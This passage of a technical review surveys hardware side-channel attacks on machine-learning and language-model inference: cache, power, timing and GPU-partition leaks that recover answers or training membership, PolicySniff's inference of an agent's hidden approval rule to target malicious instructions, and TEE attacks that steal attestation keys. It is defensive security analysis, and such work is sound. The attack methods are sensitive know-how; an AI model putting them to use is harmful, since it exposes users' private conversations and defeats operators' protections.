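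This is a sensible setting for an audit, but it makes TranScope a limited threat to models in the cloud. The experiments used a core reserved for the model and needed permission to read the performance counters. An owner can arrange this, but an ordinary cloud customer usually can't on a machine that serves someone else's model. The language models in the experiments also have public weights, so an auditor could calculate their confidence scores directly. The case for using hardware is stronger for closed models, which the experiments don't include.

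Kalyanapu and colleagues present the output as corroborating evidence and aim to meet the Daubert standard, which US federal courts use to judge whether expert testimony is reliable. Judges can consider a method's error rate, among other factors. The newspaper experiment doesn't provide one, and the error rates for gibberish are a poor guide to how often TranScope would wrongly indicate that a developer had used a particular article.

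A better test would compare articles from the same publisher and the same months that a developer had randomly included in or left out of the training data. Pythia would suit a similar experiment because its training data is public. Researchers could then repeat the measurements on a second model that has the same tokenizer but was not trained on the disputed texts. If both models produced the same counter readings, the readings would be due to the tokenizer or the text, and researchers could not use them to tell whether a text was in the training data.

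Access is another obstacle, because OpenAI runs its commercial models on servers it controls. An outside auditor would need its cooperation or a court order. A court that can order access to the model may also be able to order access to records of the training data, which would be more direct evidence.

Owners of data that is not yet public can also mark it before a developer collects it and later test whether a model trained on it. *Anonymity Unveiled* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) describes a tool for this called MembershipTracker. An owner who chooses marks at random can estimate the false positive rate directly by comparing the published marks with others kept back. Marking can't help with articles that developers have already copied.

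### Power traces from small devices

Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) avoid the distribution-shift problem in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* by splitting each image collection at random into members and non-members. They ran two small image classifiers without early exits on two microcontrollers, the simple processors inside many household and medical devices.

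The attacker connects a probe to the device, submits an image and records the power draw 105 million times a second. The power varies because the circuits switch differently for different numbers, even when the instructions are the same. The attacker trains four imitation models on similar data and records their power draw on an identical device to learn how it differs between images that were in the training data and images that weren't. The attacker must also know the true class of the image, but doesn't need to see the model's answer.

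For the simpler of the two classifiers on the faster microcontroller, the results were:

| Images | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | AUC from power | AUC from the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100% | 92% | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 99.9% | 83% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR10 (objects and animals) | 85% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| CINIC10 (objects and animals) | 94% | 19% | 0.91 | 0.94 |

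An attacker can tell whether an image was in the training set nearly as well from power measurements as from the model's own probabilities. But the leak is large only where the model has memorised its training images and fails on new ones. If a model classifies 94% of training images correctly but only 19% of others, an attacker can infer membership from its mistakes alone. When Sanjaya and Mishra used only images that the CINIC10 model classified correctly, the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.69.

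More training data also weakened the attack. For images of digits, the AUC fell from 0.79 with 200 training images to 0.57 with 5,000. Few of the results would support a confident claim that a particular image was in the training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 20% of the training images for CINIC10 and only 1.4% for MNIST.

The leak was strongest near the end of the computation, where the model picks the class with the highest score. Removing that part of the recording barely changed the result for CINIC10, because the steps just before it leak as well. Protecting only the final step would therefore help little.

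Among the membership attacks here, this result is the best evidence that a model running a fixed sequence of steps can still leak whether an input was in its training data, because members and non-members differ only in whether the model trained on them. It applies to tiny models on hardware that an attacker can physically touch. The largest dataset in the main tests had 2,000 training images per model, each shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, so the result doesn't show what a large language model on a shared server would leak.

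GhostTrace uses counters on a graphics processor instead of a power probe. IEEE's *HOST 2026 Program* (2026) lists it as a talk by Srivastava, Menon and colleagues at a hardware security conference in Washington on 6 May. According to Sanjaya and Mishra, it classifies inputs as members or non-members of the training data without using the model's outputs or internal parameters. Kalyanapu and colleagues say it targets image models and is less accurate than TranScope, which they attribute to graphics processors having fewer counters. TranScope's best results come from comparisons with random inputs, so the difference in accuracy is informative only if both attacks faced equally hard tests.

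### How skipped zeros reveal hidden attributes

*FEATUREBLEED* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) targets a different secret, the private information that many services retrieve from a database and combine with a user's request. A hospital's system, for example, might take a patient number, look up the patient's history and return only a recommendation. The attack tries to infer the hidden information from how long the reply takes.

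The attack relies on zeros inside the neural network. Many networks replace every negative intermediate value with zero, and the number of zeros depends on the input, including the part from the database. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so a chip can save time and energy by skipping the multiplication. A chip that does this finishes sooner when there are more zeros, even though the software requests the same operations for every patient. In one comparison, records with one surgical procedure produced 4% more zeros than records with another, and the chip processed them faster.

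The attacker sends queries about people whose attributes they know and records the response times. A classifier trained on these records then guesses a new person's attribute from the response time, the model's answer and whatever else the attacker knows about that person. The attacker doesn't need to run a program on the server.

Asher and colleagues identified the right surgical procedure from ten options in 61% of cases on both AMX and the older AVX unit, and in 70.3% of cases on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy on the A100 ranged from 99% for caesarean sections to 24% for operations on blood vessels. On medical scans, they identified the right organ out of 11 only 25% of the time.

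Timing doesn't account for all of these results. Someone who knows a patient's age and sex can often guess a procedure such as a caesarean section or a prostate operation without knowing the response time. Asher and colleagues compare their results with random guessing, which doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of the other facts. A better baseline would be a classifier given the same information except the response time.

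Their largest headline number, an "adversarial advantage" of 98.87 percentage points, also needs care. For caesarean sections, the gap between the attack and random guessing was 98.98 − 10, or about 89 points. The higher number comes from rescaling the gap so that a perfect attack scores 100:

advantage = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.9898 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.9887

The timing differences were mostly 20,000 to 30,000 cycles, or roughly 10 microseconds on a 3 GHz chip. That is large for a side channel, but delays from a database lookup or a busy network can easily vary by more, so a remote attacker would probably have to average the timings of many replies. Asher and colleagues argue that the attack is robust over a network, but they don't report how accuracy changes with distance or traffic.

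It is also unclear how much of this applies to language models. The largest network in the study of model size had about a million parameters, and many recent language models use smoother functions that rarely produce exact zeros. A gap of this size could go unnoticed in TranScope's timing results, because agreement to within 1.2% on a run of 52 million cycles allows a difference of about 600,000 cycles.

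Unlike GATEBLEED and TranScope, FeatureBleed uses only the total response time, so padding every reply to the longest possible running time would hide the signal. Intel and Nvidia confirmed the findings but told Asher and colleagues that they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, because the timing differences are inherent in the optimisations that make their chips fast. Both companies recommended software defences.

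## Can a program on the same machine learn what users type and what the model answers?

FeatureBleed infers one hidden attribute at a time. Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 target the conversation, and in laboratory tests some reconstructed most of a model's answer. Answers are easier to recover than prompts because a model produces an answer one token at a time, and each token can leave its own trace, but it processes a whole prompt at once, which mixes the traces.

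### Reading answers from the processor's cache

A language model produces tokens as numbers, and software has to turn them back into text before anyone can read the answer. This step, called detokenization, runs on the CPU even when the model runs on a graphics processor. The CPU looks up each number in a table in main memory. Each token's entry stays in the same place while the program runs, so the CPU reads the same memory every time the model produces that token.

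Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, used these reads to reconstruct the answers of models running on a laptop and a desktop computer. The attacker's program needs no administrator rights and could be an ordinary app or a code editor plugin, but it must run on the same core as the detokenizer at the same time. Many processors allow this through simultaneous multithreading, which lets one core run two programs at once. The two programs then share L1, the core's smallest and fastest cache.

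The L1 cache is divided into 64 sets, and the address of a piece of data determines which set it goes into. If each table entry takes up *E* bytes, the entry for token number *r* goes into set number:

set = ⌊(*r* × *E* mod 4096) / 64⌋

Here 4096 is the size of a memory page in bytes, and 64 is the size of a cache line. The attacker fills all 64 sets with its own data, waits for the victim to look up a token, and then checks which set has lost data. Even a perfect measurement would only narrow the token down to one of 64 groups. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so roughly 500 tokens share each set. Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so roughly 2,000 share each set.

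The attacker also has to measure at the right moment, because other activity constantly disturbs such a small cache. Weiss and colleagues detected lookups by timing reads of the shared library code that performs them. A fast read means the victim has just run that code. In a test with 1.2 million lookups, this method caught 97.7% of them with no false alarms. After detecting a lookup on the desktop, the attacker waited 8 microseconds and then measured the cache for 15 microseconds.

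A single measurement still reveals very little. A classifier that the researchers trained to name the token from one measurement was right less than 1% of the time. They therefore sorted the measurements into 64 groups, gave each group a symbol, and trained a language model to translate sequences of symbols into text. This is like solving a cipher in which hundreds of words share each symbol, which is possible because few of the word sequences that fit the symbols make sense.

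The attacker sends its own prompts to the victim's model to learn which symbols go with which tokens. This took about 250 prompts and six minutes. The attacker has to repeat it whenever the victim restarts the software, because the table moves to a new place in memory.

The table shows how often another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, classified the reconstruction as having the same meaning as the original. The ranges cover two computers and two software libraries.

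| Type of answer | Phi-3-mini, first 32 tokens | Phi-3-mini, full answer | Llama 3, first 32 tokens | Llama 3, full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation | 55–62% | 84–87% | 26–45% | 57–75% |
| Medical advice | 64–85% | 90–93% | 34–52% | 60–81% |
| Computer code | 85–90% | 88–96% | 50–82% | 49–87% |

These figures come from a lenient test. GPT-4.1-mini counted one reconstruction as a success even though it was about cyanobacteria and fungi and the original sentence was about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. Weiss and colleagues also used a stricter test, which required a similarity score of at least 0.9 out of 1. At best, 45% of the opening segments passed in general conversation and 63% in medical advice.

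The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The researchers recorded the cache pattern of each token separately and then matched the recordings to existing texts. They ran one live test, on OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents on a personal computer. The success rate for the first 32 tokens fell to 30% in that test, from 62% in the matching controlled test. On a newer Intel processor, the rate was 38% for Phi-3-mini and 32% for Llama 3. An attacker on the right core can therefore often learn what an answer is about, and sometimes its exact words, but can learn the prompt only if the answer reveals it.

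According to Weiss and colleagues, two earlier cache attacks on local models required the attacker and the victim to share the model's own data in memory, which a standard installation often doesn't allow. The new attack only needs them to share library code, which they do by default. Switching off simultaneous multithreading blocks the new attack.

### The shape and content of an image

Models that accept images can leak information before they produce any text. Older ones, such as LLaVA 1.5, shrink every image to the same square, so each image takes about the same time to process. Newer ones cut the image into tiles to preserve detail, and the number of tiles, and therefore the processing time, depends on the image's shape. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, processes a portrait image as two tiles and a square image as four, plus a small overview of the whole image in each case.

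Hadad and Guri (2026), in *Shape and Substance*, measured the effect on an Intel desktop processor. Portrait images took about 48 seconds and square ones about 110, and the times for the two groups did not overlap. Any program on the computer can detect this difference by checking how long the processor stays busy. The gap also appeared on an AMD processor (18 seconds compared with 29) and with another model, Qwen2-VL. Portrait and landscape images took the same time, so the attacker can't tell them apart.

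The attacker needs permission to read performance counters to learn something about the content. On the Intel processor, images of the same size caused between 16.9 and 17.9 billion cache misses. Random noise caused the fewest and X-rays the most. Hadad and Guri combined timing and cache misses to sort images into four classes, and classified 84% of them correctly.

That accuracy depends partly on how the test was set up. Two of the classes contained only portrait images and the other two only square ones, so the running time alone always narrowed the choice to two. The cache misses were then needed only to distinguish medical reports from X-rays, or encrypted data from technical drawings, where guessing would be right half the time. All the images were synthetic, and a script had generated each class in its own style. Real photographs and scans vary much more. On the AMD processor, which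 has a cache twice as large, noise and X-rays caused the same number of misses. An attacker can therefore dependably learn the shape of an image from models that use tiles, but the evidence that an attacker can learn what the image shows is weak.

### Leaks from expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, GATEBLEED could tell experts apart only if they differed in size. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that experts of equal size also leak information, because each occupies its own part of memory and handles a different number of tokens.

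They mainly studied DeepSeek-V2 Lite, an open model with 16 billion parameters. In each of its 26 expert layers, a router chooses six of 64 experts for every token. There are about 75 million ways to choose six from 64, so even one layer's choice carries a lot of information about the token.

An attacker can recover more from the model's answer than from the user's prompt. The model generates its answer one token at a time, so the attacker can record which experts ran for each token and translate that record back into text. The model processes the prompt's tokens all together, so the attacker sees only how many went to each expert. These totals can reveal the prompt's subject but not its words.

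Prompts about less similar subjects are easier to tell apart. When Ding and colleagues compared prompts about the common cold with prompts about haemophilia, 353 of the 1,664 experts processed significantly different numbers of tokens, compared with only 85 for liver cancer and colon cancer.

The researchers report success rates of 99.8% in inferring private details from health-related prompts and 92.8% in reconstructing answers. They used a language model to generate the health prompts from public records. The attacker knew which model the victim was using, had trained on similar text, and had a fixed list of 116 possible illnesses. Real prompts vary more, so 99.8% is probably close to an upper limit.

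Ding and colleagues demonstrated four ways to observe the experts:

- **Cache use on a CPU.** The attacker shares a core with the model and measures how long each expert keeps the cache busy, which shows how many tokens it handled.
- **Memory pages on a CPU.** The attacker asks the operating system to move one page of each expert out of memory, waits for the model to produce a token, and times a read of each page. The six fast reads belong to the experts that ran.
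- **Performance counters on a graphics processor.** The number of threads in use matches the number of tokens that each expert handles.
- **The TLB on a graphics processor.** The attacker clears this store of address translations and then checks which ones the model has brought back. Neighbouring experts share entries, which causes an error rate of 3.4%.

Weiss and colleagues point out that shared pages of expert data and access to a graphics processor's counters are special arrangements, which limits where three of these methods would work. The cache method does not need them, but it gives only the totals for a prompt.

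### Taking turns on a graphics processor

Cloud providers sometimes divide an expensive graphics processor (GPU) among several customers. The most direct leak occurs when one program leaves data on the GPU that the next program can read.

Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a vulnerability called LeftoverLocals in January 2024. It affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. Programs on these chips use a small, fast working memory, and the chips did not clear it between programs. An attacker who shared the GPU could run a program that copied whatever was still there. Sorensen and Khlaaf used the copies to reconstruct a language model's answers.

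LeftoverLocals exposed the data itself, so the attacker did not have to infer anything from timing. It was also easier to fix, because clearing the memory removes the leak. Qualcomm and Imagination released software fixes, AMD announced an optional driver mode, and Apple said its newest chips at the time already included a fix. Timing leaks are harder to close with such fixes, because they come from programs sharing the same hardware.

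By default, programs share an Nvidia GPU through time-slicing, in which the GPU runs one program for a short period, then switches to the next. A program that repeatedly times a small task can tell when another program is active, because the task takes longer.

In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) used time-slicing to find out whether an AI agent's hidden instructions required it to ask the user before taking a consequential action or let it act without asking. An attacker who knew which agents act without asking could aim malicious instructions at them.

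The victim was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model running on an Nvidia A100. It had processed the hidden instructions before the attacker began measuring, and the task that followed was the same under both rules. But the rule still affected which experts the router chose for the task. The software ran each chosen expert separately, so the choice changed the running time. In one experiment, the average difference between the two rules was 83 milliseconds.

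In the main test, the attacker identified the rule 94% of the time. The attack was still 89% accurate on tasks where both rules led to the same decision, so it detects more than the agent's decision.

The attacker needs to know a lot in advance, including the model, both possible rules, the exact task and the order of the requests. The attack also requires that no other customer's work is running on the same part of the GPU. The measurements slow the victim's typical request from 2.5 seconds to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would probably notice. Measuring less often reduced this to 3.8 seconds, but accuracy fell to 63%. The attack reveals which of two known settings is in use, but none of the conversation.

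### What GPU partitions still share

Nvidia introduced a stronger form of separation, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), with the A100 in 2020. MIG divides a GPU into as many as seven partitions that run at the same time. Each has its own computing cores, portion of the L2 cache and channels to the GPU's memory. When Fu and colleagues ran their timing program in a neighbouring partition, it detected nothing.

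However, partitions still share some parts of the chip and its software. According to the 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, MIG does not securely divide the last level of the TLB, and two cooperating programs can use this level to communicate across partitions. Fu and colleagues also had a program deliberately send a signal from one partition to another, using the power reading for the whole board.

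In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) found a leak in the L2 cache, which MIG does divide. They first confirmed that a program in one partition can't push another partition's data out of the cache, so the usual cache attacks fail. The leak comes from memory barriers, which are instructions that make the GPU finish earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. The GPU's driver triggers barriers whenever a program launches a kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU. On Nvidia's H100, a barrier in one partition also affects the cache in the others.

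One type of read takes about 0.7% longer, or roughly 11 clock cycles, while a neighbouring program is launching kernels in quick succession. The slowdown is small but steady enough for an attacker to detect the launches with ordinary code and no special permissions.

Language models launch kernels in patterns that differ between models, so the attacker can work out which one is running. The pattern also changes when the model stops reading the prompt and starts generating the answer, so the attacker can time each phase and estimate the number of tokens in the prompt and in the answer. Gu and colleagues note that these lengths can be clues to the topic of a task, but the attack doesn't recover any words.

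*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes two more leaks between partitions on Nvidia's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, but its own memory is faster, so the hardware counts how often the GPU reads each 2 MB region of CPU memory. After 256 reads, the driver moves the page in use to the GPU's memory. The GPU has only 256 of these counters, and all its partitions share them. The partitions also share the driver.

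Two cooperating programs can create a covert channel in two ways. In the first, the sender uses so many counters that the receiver loses its own, and the receiver notices that its page hasn't moved. This channel carried 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. In the second, the sender keeps the driver busy, so the receiver's page moves late. This channel carried 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate, but it worked in only about half of the runs.

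At these speeds, a malicious program could send a page of text to an accomplice in a few seconds. An ordinary victim reveals far less. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues used the delays to observe ordinary programs, they could mainly tell which program from a known list was running:

| What the victim was running | Number of candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sample GPU programs | 25 | 94% |
| CPU benchmark programs | 25 | 89% |
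| Language models | 20 | 94% |
| Language models, after training on another provider's machine | 20 | 72% |

The victims in the second row didn't use the GPU. They leaked information because their memory operations on the CPU also delayed the driver.

The researchers also estimated how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They tested 20 short prompts on one small model, Gemma 3 1B, with only one request running at a time. The model was also very slow, taking about 39 seconds to produce 128 tokens. At roughly 0.3 seconds per token, an error of 4.6 tokens corresponds to about 1.4 seconds. If the timing error stayed the same for a model that produced 50 tokens per second, the estimate would be off by about 70 tokens.

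Nvidia acknowledged the findings but told the researchers it did not consider them a security issue. It said that the leak is coarse-grained and that customers who don't trust each other don't share the link between the chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't require a shared link. The leak is coarse for ordinary victims, as Nvidia says, but the covert channels are fast enough to matter to anyone who relies on MIG to contain a malicious program.

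### Two GPUs in the same server

Customers who each have a whole GPU share nothing inside the chip, but GPUs in the same server may still use the same main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* describes an attacker who uses one GPU to repeatedly read their own data from main memory and times the reads. The reads slow down when a victim on another GPU writes to many different pages of main memory.

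The cause seems to be address translation. A GPU's requests to main memory pass through a translation unit with its own TLB. When the GPU uses many pages, this unit looks up more translations in main memory, and the extra traffic delays other memory requests. The signal disappeared when the researchers turned translation off and returned when they turned it back on.

This is slow as a covert channel. Two cooperating programs reliably exchanged 20 bits per second, so sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 13 seconds.

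The attacker can also estimate the length of a language model's answers, because the slowdown lasts as long as the model is generating. The headline result is a rank correlation of 0.99 between the estimated and actual lengths, where 1 would mean the attacker ranked the answers perfectly by length, but the researchers had set those lengths themselves. When the model chose where to stop, up to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

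Both results count only the cases in which the attacker could tell where one request ended and the next began. In tests on three larger models, the attacker could do this in six of nine runs, but not when requests were a second or less apart or when the model handled two at once.

Response length sometimes reveals whether the model refused a request, since refusals are often short. For a small Qwen model, the attacker guessed correctly about 96% of the time. The method didn't work for Mistral-7B because the model refused only two of 22 forbidden requests and answered the others at full length.

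These attacks require a victim that writes to main memory continuously, as some models do when they are too large for the GPU and keep part of their data in main memory. The researchers found no leak in any of the four configurations they tested of vLLM with LMCache, a widely used combination of serving software that writes in short bursts. An operator can prevent the attack by placing customers on GPUs that use different memory controllers. A victim on the same controller delayed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds, while one on a different controller delayed them by 0.3 nanoseconds.

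### Text, length or type of work

| Attack | What the attacker can recover | Where the attacker's program runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | Answers, often only the general meaning | Same CPU core |
| Ding and colleagues | Answers, and private details from prompts | Same CPU core or same GPU |
| LeftoverLocals | Answers | Same GPU |
| Hadad and Guri | The shape of an image, and possibly its type | Same computer |
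| Fu and colleagues | Which of two settings an agent uses | Same GPU, and same partition if it has any |
| Gu and colleagues | Which model is running, and the length of prompts and answers | Another partition of the same GPU |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Which program or model is running, and the total length | Another partition of the same GPU |
| *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* | The length of answers, and sometimes whether the model refused | Another GPU in the same server |

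To recover text, an attacker needs either leftover data or a signal that depends on which token is being processed, such as the position of an entry in a table or the set of experts that ran. Separate partitions and separate GPUs hide most of these signals. The remaining signals mostly show when the victim is busy and for how long, which depends on the number of tokens and very little on which tokens they are.

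A more precise measurement could change this. Weiss and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed chatbot answers from encrypted network traffic, using the length of each token rather than that of the whole answer. None of the attacks across partitions or GPUs has yet measured individual tokens.

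## Does encrypting data while it is being processed close the leak?

A machine's operator can normally read a customer's data in memory without using a side channel. Encrypting data on disks and networks doesn't prevent this, because a program has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing aims to remove the operator's access by running the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

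A trusted execution environment (TEE) stops the operator from reading memory directly, but it leaves much of the timing and many memory-access patterns visible. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to the server can get past the encryption with equipment costing under $1,000.

### What a TEE encrypts

The main TEEs on servers are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine, and Intel's older SGX, which protects part of an application, called an enclave. All three encrypt data as it moves from the processor to main memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, explains that the encryption engines sit in the processor's memory controllers. Each virtual machine has its own key, which the hypervisor cannot access. Data in the caches stays unencrypted because encrypting every cache access would be too slow.

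Inside the processor, access rules keep other programs from reading the protected data. But the caches are still shared, so the timing differences that cache attacks exploit remain.

### How a customer checks a remote machine

A customer can't see the server, so they rely on attestation for evidence that it is running their software in a TEE. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software at launch and signs it with a secret key, and the chip's manufacturer issues a certificate for that key. The customer checks the signature, the fingerprint and the firmware version before sending any private data.

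Most large models also need a GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how Nvidia's confidential mode works with TDX. The hardware and drivers encrypt traffic between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs. The customer checks a signed report from the processor and another from the GPU, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only if both checks succeed. Outsiders have trouble verifying the design because the underlying system is proprietary, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) points out.

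### Equal data, equal ciphertext

Server TEEs encrypt memory with a method that has only three inputs:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. Someone watching the connection between the processor and the memory can't decrypt it, but can tell when an address holds a value it held before. If they also know what the program wrote earlier, they can build a dictionary that links ciphertexts to values.

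Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this weakness in *TEE.fail* to steal attestation keys. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, and recorded the traffic passing through it. Earlier work had estimated the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a machine's operator already has.

To sign an attestation report, the processor generates a secret one-time number. The signing code uses this number a few bits at a time to pick entries from a table. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the code filled the table. They could then recognise which entries the code later picked and work out the bits of the secret number. Recording a single signature was enough to recover one of Intel's attestation keys.

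Writing constant-time code, whose running time and memory accesses don't depend on the secret, doesn't prevent this. The researchers also extracted signing keys on an AMD server from the constant-time signing code in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. *Obelix* (2025) notes that constant-time code is particularly vulnerable to attacks on ciphertext. Such code often writes to the same address whatever the secret is, so an attacker can tell whether the value changed by checking whether the ciphertext did.

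TEE.fail followed two attacks on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

| Attack | Memory | What the device does | Cost | TEEs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory accesses | Under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap also extracted an attestation key. Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can use one address to reach data that the TEE protects at the other. Intel's firmware checks for such overlaps when the server starts. The Battering RAM device evades this kind of check by behaving normally at first, then turning malicious "with just a flip of a switch", as the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). Intel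 and AMD had already released software fixes for BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, according to KU Leuven.

The TEE.fail attack would fit into a maintenance visit, though accounts differ on how long it takes. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) gives three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15 minutes, compared with under 45 for WireTap.

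The consequences for AI go beyond the server that the attacker opens. With a stolen Intel key, the attacker can sign a report about a protected virtual machine that doesn't exist. Chuang and colleagues also found that they could present a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They combined the forged report with the other computer's attestation to run a language-model interface that had no TEE protection but still passed Nvidia's attestation. A customer would see valid certificates, but the operator could read their prompts.

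### Should a TEE protect against the operator?

AMD and Intel both treat these attacks as outside what their products promise. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's position that such attacks are out of scope, and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. In an earlier notice about WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

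Intel disclosed the limitation in advance. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), first published in 2021, warns that the encryption protects against a physical attacker only if they see the ciphertext once, not if they keep observing it as the data changes.

Chuang and colleagues reply that many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. Johnson and colleagues support this point in Intel's own paper, writing that most hardware owners would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data either". But the operator controls the building, so a TEE that relies on the operator for physical security can't protect against a dishonest one. It is still useful against an intruder who takes over the hypervisor remotely, or an administrator who can't enter the server room.

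The danger is greatest where anyone can contribute a server, as in some blockchain networks, because the attacker can work undisturbed at home. The essay on permissionless TEEs argues that the attack would be much harder in a large cloud data centre, which has armed guards and biometric locks. It adds that installing an interposer there would probably leave traces or witnesses. KU Leuven, however, names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible ways to gain access to the hardware.

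One response is to attest who controls the machine. AMD already lets registered cloud providers use special signing keys, and Intel has introduced endorsements that a platform's owner can sign. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a version for several vendors' TEEs. An organisation signs a certificate for each of its chips, and the customer checks that the chip in the attestation report is one of them. The check adds about 5 milliseconds. It would expose a server in someone's home that was being passed off as one in a cloud data centre, even if the attacker had stolen that server's attestation key. It doesn't protect against attacks by the organisation's own staff, which Sakurai explicitly excludes.

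### What stronger memory encryption would cost

A hardware fix would add a number that changes with every write:

ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, data)

Encrypting each block of memory with a counter that changes on every write would make the same data produce different ciphertext each time. SGX on personal computers worked this way, but the processor needs each block's counter to decrypt it, and a server has too many blocks to keep all the counters on the chip. If the counters are in main memory, an attacker with an active interposer could restore an old counter along with the old data.

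The early version of SGX prevented this with an integrity tree. Each level of the tree holds values for checking the level below, and the top level stays inside the processor, where an interposer can't reach it. But a read from memory may then require several more reads to check the counters. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) describes the same overhead in designs for AI chips.

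According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel abandoned this approach on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, a factor of 2,048. Johnson and colleagues write that each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight. Covering 1 TB would therefore take four more levels, each of which could add another memory access. The alternative was to store about 2,048 times as much of the tree on the chip.

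The counters also take up space. If every 64-byte block had an eight-byte counter, a server with 1 TB of memory would need 128 GB for the counters. Designs that pack counters more tightly would need less.

A design with less overhead could use counters without a tree. This would defeat a device that only records traffic, as in TEE.fail, but an active device could still restore old counters and make the processor reuse them. Intel's newer processors instead offer an optional integrity check, which Intel recommends as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM. The check can detect some tampering, but it doesn't hide repeated ciphertext.

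An update cannot add counters or a tree to existing servers. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine in current processors. Sakurai concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic.

### How much does today's protection slow a model down?

Without the tree, memory encryption adds only a small delay to each access. In AI workloads, much of the remaining slowdown comes from encrypting communication with the GPU. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found that confidential mode on Nvidia's H100 reduced throughput by 4% to 8%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports larger losses when many requests arrive at once. Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200.

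| Test | GPU | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100 | 11.5–20.2% |
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured software | B200 | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid, training on eight GPUs | B200 | 10–13% |

The large gap between the two B200 results for serving models comes mostly from how the software sends work to the GPU. In confidential mode, each instruction to start a GPU program travels over an encrypted channel and takes about 16 microseconds, up from 3.5. Asad and Grunseid simulated one step of text generation with 181 such instructions. Sending them separately made the step take 2.4 times as long as it did without protection. When the software recorded them all in advance and sent them as one package, the step took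 only 4% longer.

The extra 12 microseconds per instruction adds up to about 2,200 microseconds over 181 instructions, which explains only part of the step's 3,700-microsecond slowdown. But Asad and Grunseid treat 12 microseconds as a minimum, and they measured about 31 per instruction on a system with eight protected GPUs.

Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs constantly exchange data, all of which the hardware has to encrypt. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that benefits from low overhead figures, and they did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes. But they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same server, and the cause they identify also explains why published results vary so much.

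Even the higher losses are small compared with those of purely cryptographic methods, which let a server compute on data it never decrypts. Forough and colleagues report that these methods add two to four orders of magnitude of overhead. At the lower end, an answer that normally takes one second would take over a minute and a half.

### What the operator can still see

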